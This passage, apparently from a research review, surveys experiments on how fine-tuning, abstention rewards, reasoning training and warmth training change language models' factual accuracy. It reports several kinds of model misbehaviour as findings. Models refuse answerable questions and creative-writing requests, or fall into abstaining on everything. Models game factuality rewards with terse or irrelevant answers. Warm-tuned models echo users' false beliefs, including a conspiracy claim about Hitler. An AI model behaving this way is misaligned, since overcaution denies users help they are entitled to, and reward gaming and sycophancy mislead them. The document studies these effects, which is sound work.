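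Early stopping is an easy remedy, but a developer who trains one model on many tasks may find that each has a different best stopping point. Another remedy is to replace the answers to the Unknown half with "I don't know". When the team did this, the peak model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% with the original answers. Further training also no longer reduced the share of its answers that were correct.

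### Adding new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* and looked for ways to prevent the loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They then tested the model on other HighlyKnown facts that they had kept out of training. Accuracy on these facts reached 93% within two epochs, while the model was learning the question format, and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% in a control run without Unknown facts, so the loss came from the new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

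| Training | Unknown facts learned | Final accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 0.946 | 0.780 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| Attention layers only | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 0.934 | 0.908 |
| All parameters, known facts only | | 0.958 |

Attention layers pass information between the words of a text, while feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and store much of what the model knows. Training only the attention layers taught the small model the question format but almost none of the new facts. This would suit a developer who wants to change how a model answers but not what it knows. Which parts to train depends on the model, however. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training the attention layers in full still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of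 matrix within them.

Self-distillation is for developers who do want the new facts. The model first trains for one epoch on known facts, and a frozen copy of it becomes the "teacher". Training then continues on the full mixture with a loss made of two parts:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ·L_distill(θ; θ₁).

L_task is the ordinary penalty for giving the example answer a low probability. L_distill is a penalty for drifting away from the teacher θ₁. It is the average over all word positions j of

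τ²·KL( softmax(z_teacher,j/τ) ‖ softmax(z_model,j/τ) ),

where z stands for the raw scores that each network gives to every possible next word. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. Kaplan and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 and the temperature τ, which controls how much the less likely words count, to 0.5. The model can still learn a new answer, but it pays for changing its other predictions along the way. Only the likeliest alternatives seem to matter. In a related test with 10,000 invented facts, applying the penalty to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as applying it to all of them, whereas 76 random tokens gave no protection. Several methods that limit changes to the parameters instead, including weight decay, left held-out accuracy between 0.80 and 0.83.

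The evidence from realistic training data is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. With ordinary training, held-out accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to 79.5% by the end. Self-distillation ended at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. The test had only 229 questions, so ordinary training finished 13 questions behind self-distillation and about six below where it began. Self-distillation did not make the answers noticeably worse. A judge model preferred them to the reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training and 47.2% for attention-only training. On this test, the same untrained model's score varied by two points between runs.

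### Habit, storage or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model may be learning to answer whether or not it has grounds. New facts may use up limited storage and push out old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts about similar things, because the network represents them in similar ways.

To separate these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. One version gave the places names spliced from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other gave them random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If a general habit of answering caused the damage, it should be equal in both versions. If a shortage of storage caused it, it should grow with the number of facts, whatever the places were called. The model learned every new fact in both versions, but with a million facts, its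 accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points after training on the names and by 4 points after training on the identifiers.

That result is hard to explain by a shortage of storage, at least up to a million facts. Interference explains it better, and a graded version of the experiment supports that explanation. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar the untrained model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities.

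| 10,000 new facts about | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Spliced names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain the pattern by treating the network as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for each answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then changes the score of the false answer "Greece" for Milan by

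η · ⟨u_Greece, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. For many new facts, the risk to Milan grows with S, the number of facts times their mean squared overlap with it.

This model gets the order in the table right but fails when the sets differ greatly in size, at least if the measured similarity is the overlap that matters. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while ten thousand spliced names give at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they did less (4 points, against 10 for the names). Kaplan and colleagues present the model as qualitative, and it probably needs a better measure of overlap.

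The experiment provides weaker evidence against the explanation that the model learned a habit of guessing. The results would be the same if the model had learned to guess when a question names something that looks like a place and to treat codes as a separate case. The held-out questions also cover only facts that the model knew, so they can't show whether it now guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer.

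A study of low-rank adaptation suggests that it does. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds a small correction,

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 1, a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 needs 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that had already been through preference tuning and abstained on 3,189 of 21,036 questions. After they trained it on one unknown fact it abstained on 758, and after ten it never abstained. Adding ten known facts to the single unknown one also brought abstentions to zero. Since most of the examples in that set were familiar, the cause was probably a training set in which every question had an answer. Interference may thus explain why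 models lose old facts, and habit why they stop admitting ignorance.

Small training sets also led the model to repeat one answer unusually often. After learning ten unknown facts, it gave the French town of Alençon as its answer 9,393 times, while the original model gave its most frequent answer 661 times.

### Which facts are most at risk

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They used extra pretraining to teach a small Qwen model the details of 2,000 of these people, then kept half of those people for testing and used the details of the other half as known facts in fine-tuning. The details of the remaining 1,000 people served as unknown facts.

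When every birth year in the fine-tuning data was new to the model, accuracy on birth years it already knew fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. For universities, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 17.9%. The training data still contained known examples of the other three attributes, which limited the loss there to about 3 points at most. It contained no such examples for real facts from Wikidata, and accuracy on those fell by 2 to 6 points.

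In experiments by Dang and colleagues, the mix of known and unknown facts within each kind of fact mattered more than the total number of unknown facts. Accuracy fell slowly as unknown facts replaced known ones of the same kind, but quickly when the researchers also deleted the remaining known ones. A company that adds a short list of its new products to the training data, and nothing else about products, might therefore do more harm than the length of the list suggests. Part of the loss could come from having too few training examples of that kind, but scores on unrelated Wikidata questions also fell faster.

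Training on new facts also reduced performance more on questions with similar wording than on questions with the same meaning. After Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts with one set of questions, its performance fell by 16.6% on questions that used similar words but had a different meaning (for instance, asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd). It fell by only 6.7% on questions that had the same meaning but used different words. Kaplan and colleagues varied the name in the question rather than the words around it, and they too found larger losses on questions that looked more like those used in training.

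Much of the knowledge that a model seems to lose when it is fine-tuned on new facts is probably still there. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts only and then on known facts, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was well above that of one trained on the same data in random order. Accuracy recovered even for an attribute that the final stage left out, which would be surprising if training had erased those facts. The model's attention to the person's name in the question had fallen during training on unknown facts, and the final stage reversed this.

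Models lose facts more easily during fine-tuning when they know them less firmly. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, ordinary training on the mixture with Unknown facts cut accuracy on MaybeKnown facts from 64% to 43%, a larger fall than on HighlyKnown ones. Training only on the best-known facts does not fully solve the problem, because it reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to under 5%, whereas the mixture left it at 14%. Gekhman and colleagues likewise got a better overall score by training on MaybeKnown facts (43.6%) than on HighlyKnown ones (40.5%).

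Mixing in known facts also helped with LoRA, but only up to a point. After training on 3,000 new facts alone, 22.2% of the test questions moved to a better-known category and 23.5% to a worse one. Adding one known fact for each new one changed these figures to 22.9% and 20.2%. Adding ten reduced the losses to 14.9%, but the model then learned only 48% of the new facts and scored lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The training questions make up 14% of the test, which inflates all of these gains. Among the other questions, losses clearly outnumbered gains.

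Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, use two LoRA corrections to separate facts from skills. Their method, Prereq-Tune, first trains a "knowledge" correction on every fact that the example answers will need. It then freezes that correction and trains a second one for the skill, such as writing biographies. Because the model already has the facts, no example requires it to guess. Finally, the developer removes the knowledge correction and keeps the skill correction. The facts can be fictitious. Liu and colleagues give an invented person several life stories, each in its own knowledge correction, so that the skill correction has to learn to report whichever story the model currently holds. They report fewer hallucinations than with earlier methods, in both short and long answers.

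### Rewriting the training answers

Most of these experiments use short factual questions and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Greater size alone may not prevent the loss of accuracy, since a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters lost 74% of its accuracy on the affected attribute when Dang and colleagues repeated their main test. Long answers pose a separate problem, because an example answer in a chatbot's training data may contain ten claims the model knows and one it doesn't, and deleting the whole example would also remove the ten known claims.

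Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, edit training answers to remove facts the base model does not appear to know. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses a stronger model to split each answer into single claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A factual claim stays if at least two of its five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with an abstention if too little remains. With Qwen3 4B as the base model, 79% of the factual claims in 3,468 training examples passed.

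Becker and colleagues compared this with three other ways of preparing the same examples. FLAME (2024) replaces the human answers to factual questions with the base model's own. UNIT (2025) removes claims that have a low probability under the base model. Evidence Rewrite, also new in their paper, starts from the base model's answers and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports. They asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against the person's Wikipedia page. The number of unsupported claims below is calculated from the other two figures. The paper calls abstentions "refusals".

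| Training answers | Supported share of claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 6 |
| UNIT | 45.1% | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

UNIT removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but halved the number of supported ones. Recall Rewrite is therefore better than UNIT if an unsupported claim does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a supported claim does good. FLAME did not help, probably because a base model's own answers contain false claims too.

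FActScore, a common measure for such tests, makes the gain look much larger. It averages the supported share over all 500 people and counts an abstention as 100% supported, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. Recall Rewrite scored 76.4 and the original answers 34.1. The 252 abstentions contribute 50.4 of Recall Rewrite's points, and the 248 biographies that the model wrote are about 52% supported on average. If abstentions counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would score 26 and the original answers 33. That would be too harsh, because the ordinary model made things up about almost all of the people on whom Recall Rewrite abstained. Becker and colleagues warn against taking the higher score to mean that the model writes better biographies at equal coverage.

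They also tested whether unfamiliar claims were the cause. Three training sets used the same prompts and the same 302 abstentions, but the base model could recall all, half or none of the factual claims in the remaining answers. In the biographies the trained models wrote, 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of claims were supported, and the models abstained 214, 13 and 4 times. Training on claims of which the base model could recall half was hardly better than training on claims it could not recall at all, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship for short answers. The average answer also shrank from 16.5 claims to 12.6 across the three sets, which may have affected the result. But the abstention counts differed widely even though all three models had seen the same examples of abstaining. Such examples seem to have little effect if the rest of the training data still requires the model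 to guess.

Recall Rewrite also made the model abstain when it should have answered. In one test, half of the questions mentioned something that doesn't exist. The model declined to answer 79% of these, up from 51% when it was trained on the original answers. But by our calculation, it also declined 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. In a test of following instructions, it declined 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing.

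Later training stages can produce similar caution. Becker and colleagues tested the public versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after each stage of its developer's training. In biographies, the share of its claims that were supported rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after preference tuning and 51.8% after reinforcement learning, while abstentions rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. The number of supported claims also rose, from 4,638 to 4,860. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same base model, reached a supported share of 47.3%, with 120 abstentions and 3,730 supported claims, but it used a different and much smaller set of examples.

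## Experiments on rewarding correct answers and abstentions

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer usually fixes the example answers before training starts, so the answers can't reflect later changes in what the model can recall. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model trains on its own current answers. It also lets researchers keep the model and the questions the same and change only the reward.

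### How a group of answers changes the model

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples several answers to one question, and a grader gives each answer i a reward r_i. The algorithm then calculates the answer's advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the changes small, Wei and colleagues remove the incentive to change a word's probability further once it has moved 20% in the favoured direction within one update. They also penalise the model for drifting from its original version.

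Suppose the model gives two answers to the question about Herman Leonard's studio, "1949", which is false, and "I don't know". If a correct answer gets a reward of +1 and anything else gets −1, both answers get −1. Their advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If an abstention gets 0 instead, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the false answer has −1. The next table shows the abstention's advantage in this group and two larger ones.

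| Answers in the group | Rewards +1 and −1 | Rewards +1, 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false, 1 abstention | 0 | +1.00 |
| 1 correct, 2 false, 1 abstention | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 3 correct, 1 abstention | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With two-valued rewards, an abstention's advantage is never positive, so abstentions can only become rarer. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, abstentions soon fell almost to zero. With three-valued rewards, an abstention's advantage is positive whenever the group contains more false answers than correct ones. This is the 50% threshold that a one-point penalty for errors implies.

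### Fewer errors, and sometimes more correct answers

Wei and colleagues use the name TruthRL for GRPO with the three-valued reward. They trained two open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B answering from memory. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

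| Method | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions | Precision when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| SFT | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 21% |
| RFT | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% | 33% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| RLHF | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% | 26% |
| RLKF | 16.5% | 39.1% | 44.4% | 30% |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
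| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with some of the answers replaced by "I don't know". Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and made the replacement if all of them were wrong. RFT divides the questions in the same way but trains on reasoning that the model itself wrote. RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, and RLKF teaches the model to prefer abstaining on questions it tends to get wrong.

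TruthRL reduced errors by 48.5 points compared with prompting, but it also reduced accuracy by 4.1 points. The two-valued reward is better than TruthRL only if a false answer does less than 0.17 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and R-Tuning is better only if a false answer does more than 5.5 times as much harm. TruthRL's truthfulness score is still only 5.7, not far above the zero that a model would score by always abstaining.

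R-Tuning also made the model abstain more often on other subjects. The model abstained on 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, although it solved 83% of them without this training. With TruthRL, it solved 85%.

One weakness of R-Tuning is that it sorts questions into known and unknown before training begins. *Beyond Reasoning* tested questions that its models had failed in all 128 attempts. After GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, the models answered 6–13% of these correctly. Labelling such questions "I don't know" therefore teaches a model to abstain on some facts it could have learned to recall.

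The same experiments help explain why the two-valued reward raises accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30% to 46%, while after SFT it was 29%, even though the training and test questions shared no facts. The trained models often reached in one or two attempts the success rate that had taken 16 or 32 attempts before training. Questions that the model had failed 128 times made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the gain, because the model occasionally answered one correctly and GRPO reinforced the answer. Accuracy did not rise meaningfully on the much harder SimpleQA, where correct answers were probably too rare to reinforce.

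TruthRL can both reduce errors and raise accuracy when the model can consult documents. With web pages, Llama's error rate on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-valued reward raised accuracy further, to 60.3%, but left errors at 39.5%. So the accuracy gain probably came from rewarding correct answers, and the option to abstain reduced it somewhat. Without documents, Llama's average accuracy fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. This difference makes sense, since training can teach a model to find an answer on a page but not to recall a fact it never stored.

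Training only for correct answers also makes majority voting less useful. When Wei and colleagues took a majority vote over more and more of the untrained Llama's answers, accuracy and abstentions rose and errors fell. After SFT or GRPO with the two-valued reward, accuracy was slightly higher, but the model hardly ever abstained, so "I don't know" could rarely win a vote. With many votes, the trained models could make more errors than the untrained one.

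Developers can set how cautious the model is by changing the reward for abstaining. The team tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstentions is best, but they judge the result by a score that also gives abstentions zero. If the score deducts more than about 1.7 points for a false answer, the reward of +0.5 does better.

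When the researchers graded answers with a simple rule instead of a model, the trained model abstained on 96% of the questions and got none right. This is probably because such rules mark correct answers as wrong when their wording differs from the reference answer, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering.

### When a model stops answering

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a three-valued reward can make a model abstain on every question, even when another model grades the answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with GRPO, which compares the rewards of a group of responses to the same question. Early in training, most of the groups from which the models could learn about abstaining contained only false answers and abstentions. GRPO makes abstaining more likely in every such group, because an abstention gets a higher reward than a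 false answer.

A smaller reward for abstaining doesn't weaken this push, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the two-answer group above, an abstention worth −0.9 would still get an advantage of +1. With batches of 64 questions, Llama soon abstained on every question. All the answers in a group then got the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

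Their remedy makes the reward depend on whether the group contains a correct answer. If it does, correct answers earn +1, and false answers and abstentions earn −1. If it doesn't, abstentions earn +1 and false answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use a simple one of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under the simple reward, a group without a correct answer has no effect, so the model can improve its recall before it becomes too cautious. In the second stage, all questions use the group-based reward.

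Both parts of the first stage are necessary. With only the group-based reward, Llama's final accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 42.7% with both. With only the simple reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

| Natural Questions | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompting | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
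| Llama, two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen, prompting | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, two-valued reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL reduced errors without the loss of accuracy that TruthRL caused here, but whether it outperforms TruthRL depends on the measure. Subtracting errors from correct answers gives KARL 26 points and TruthRL 23 with Llama, but with Qwen KARL gets 2 and TruthRL 7. Gao and colleagues prefer a "reliability" score that penalises frequent abstention more heavily. On that score, KARL leads TruthRL 51 to 26 with Qwen.

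Part of the difference may be that KARL sets a lower threshold for answering. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group attempt the question. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the eighth earns an average of 2p − 1 for answering, where p is the chance of being right, and 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1 for abstaining. Answering therefore earns more once p exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's reward. A lower threshold produces more correct answers and more false ones, as in the table.

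### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography may contain thirty claims, and a reward that only recognises correct, false and absent answers can't describe it well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use one model to split each answer into claims and check them against web search results. If F of the T claims have support, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·b,

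where b is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to the supported share of claims. Adding 1 to T means that one supported claim scores 0.50 and ten score 0.91, so a single safe sentence is no longer a perfect answer. The second term rewards detail.

The last term is meant to keep answers relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

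The table gives averages over six tests for Llama 3.1 8B, with different parts of the reward switched on.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
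| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

This model made more supported claims under every version of the reward, and about half as many unsupported ones under most versions, so it had not simply learned to say less. But the reward that produced the highest share of supported claims also produced the least preferred answers, because they contained more true statements of little relevance. No people checked these results, so they depend on the models that checked the claims and judged the answers.

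In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a stricter reward. An answer earns 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. This reward favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 35% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 12% of the time.

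After this training, the biographies written by Qwen3-8B shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so most of what the model dropped was wrong. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers. The checker also looks only for contradictions, so the model loses no reward for a false claim that the web pages don't address.

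The same training taught the model to abstain on short questions. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, its error rate fell from 71% to 27% and it abstained on 55% of the questions. When the researchers told it to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its knowledge. Rewarding long answers for general quality, as rated by another model, instead raised the share of false claims from 61.9% to 65.4%.

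Other models lose true content when the reward ignores what they leave out. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with a reward for the average truth of its claims. On LongWiki, a test of long answers, the share of claims that were supported rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, a measure of how many supported facts an answer contains, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%.

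To prevent this, the team built a checklist for each training question by sampling eight answers from the base model and keeping the important claims that Wikipedia supported. An answer earned part of its reward for including claims on the checklist. Training with both rewards raised the supported share to 55.2% and recall to 68.1%. Training with the checklist reward alone slightly lowered the supported share.

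### Training models to reason

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to write out reasoning before they answer. Most of this training uses mathematics and programming, where a grader can check the result. Its effect on factual accuracy is less clear, partly because training a model to reason is different from having it reason when it answers.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of questions correctly without reasoning and about 28% with it, even though most of the questions need only one fact and little working out. Some of the benefit came from extra computation, since accuracy was still 26.2% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The rest came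 mainly from recalling related facts. For example, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal after listing the first nine.

However, the recalled facts can be false. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, 41.4% of final answers were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. The gap narrowed but did not disappear when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, so part of it comes from hard questions that produce both false facts and wrong answers.

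Calderon and colleagues also conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. Training on mathematics may not teach a model the best way to reason when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding a short cue to the prompt raised recall by about one point on two sets of factual questions but lowered mathematics scores in three models. The paper proposes rewarding correct recall directly.

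In most comparisons of released models, those with reasoning training make more false statements. In the long-answer tests of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 44.7% of the claims by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, were supported, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. R1 also made a smaller number of supported claims. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, had a smaller share of supported claims than Qwen2.5-32B (38.3% against 51.4%) but a larger number of them. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared these pairs and several smaller ones on three other benchmarks and also found more hallucination after reasoning training. In 200 cases examined by hand, most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

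OpenAI reported a similar change in its own products. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports that the hallucination rate on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* explains that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct ones and more false ones. It attributes o4-mini's higher rate to the smaller model's more limited knowledge. All three are reasoning models, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of adding reasoning.

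Released models usually differ in several ways at once, and the order of training stages may matter. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found more factual errors in some models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone or reinforcement learning alone, but reported that SFT followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards was effective. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still describes the effect of complete training as disputed.

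Reasoning training does not inevitably produce a high error rate. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini is also a reasoning model, yet it made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Wei and colleagues found a smaller difference between the larger models. Across their four benchmarks, GPT-5 had an average error rate of 28.3% and an accuracy of 65.1%, while o3 had an average error rate of 32.7% and an accuracy of 66.7%.

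## Experiments on fine-tuning for a warm tone and for users' approval

Developers also tune models for qualities that cannot be checked against an answer key, such as friendliness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy in five models. They found that the warmer versions made more mistakes, although in principle a change in tone should not alter facts such as the year Herman Leonard opened his studio.

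### The same answers in warmer words

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users shared online and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in the voice of a close, supportive friend. They told GPT-4o to keep every fact and checked a sample of 50 rewrites. They then made a warm version of each original model with two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small, older model, to calculate how much more probable a reply was after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

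Both versions of each model then answered 500 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical examination questions, reworded as if about a relative). They also answered 125 questions from Disinfo, a set about conspiracy theories and similar claims. GPT-4o marked the answers. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes some of the worst answers. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral Small replied that many believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

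Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for the model and the question set. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

Except on Disinfo, where declining counted as correct, these error rates leave out replies in which the model declined to answer, so they equal 100% minus precision when answering. This affects the comparison for the Llama models. According to the preprint, the original Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts and the warm version declined 50. If the warm model got all the extra questions it answered wrong, that would raise its measured error rate on MedQA by up to 4 points. The change in declining can't explain the results for GPT-4o, which declined 40 prompts before the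 training and 35 after.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, and the University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear*, repeats the range without the average. The higher figures come mostly from two models and from questions with added text. The researchers added sentences expressing an emotion, a relationship with the chatbot or the importance of the answer, and in half of the conditions the user also stated a false belief. The table, based on the preprint, shows the increase in errors in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets.

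| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

Only about a third of the 90 combinations of model, added sentence and belief show an increase of 10 points or more, and most of those involve Mistral Small or Qwen. The range "10 to 30 points" therefore fits the bad cases but overstates the typical increase.

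The paper's own estimate of the gap for sad users is 11.9 points, averaged across models. Sadness greatly widened the gap for Qwen and the two Llama models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. When users expressed admiration for the model, the average gap shrank to 5.2 points.

When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', averaged over all the added sentences. Without a false belief, the gap was 7.6 points. Warmth training therefore increased sycophancy, but the false belief accounts for only about 3.4 of the 11 points.

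### Four checks on the cause

Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether the training had damaged the models' general abilities. The warm versions scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a mathematics test, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. This makes general damage or weakened guardrails an unlikely explanation for the four larger models' results, though not for Llama 8B's. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and the main experiment used free-text answers, where tone can affect content more.

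Answer length was another possible cause. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original ones. The grader accepted an answer if any part of it was right, which favours longer replies. Controlling for length lowered the estimated effect only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

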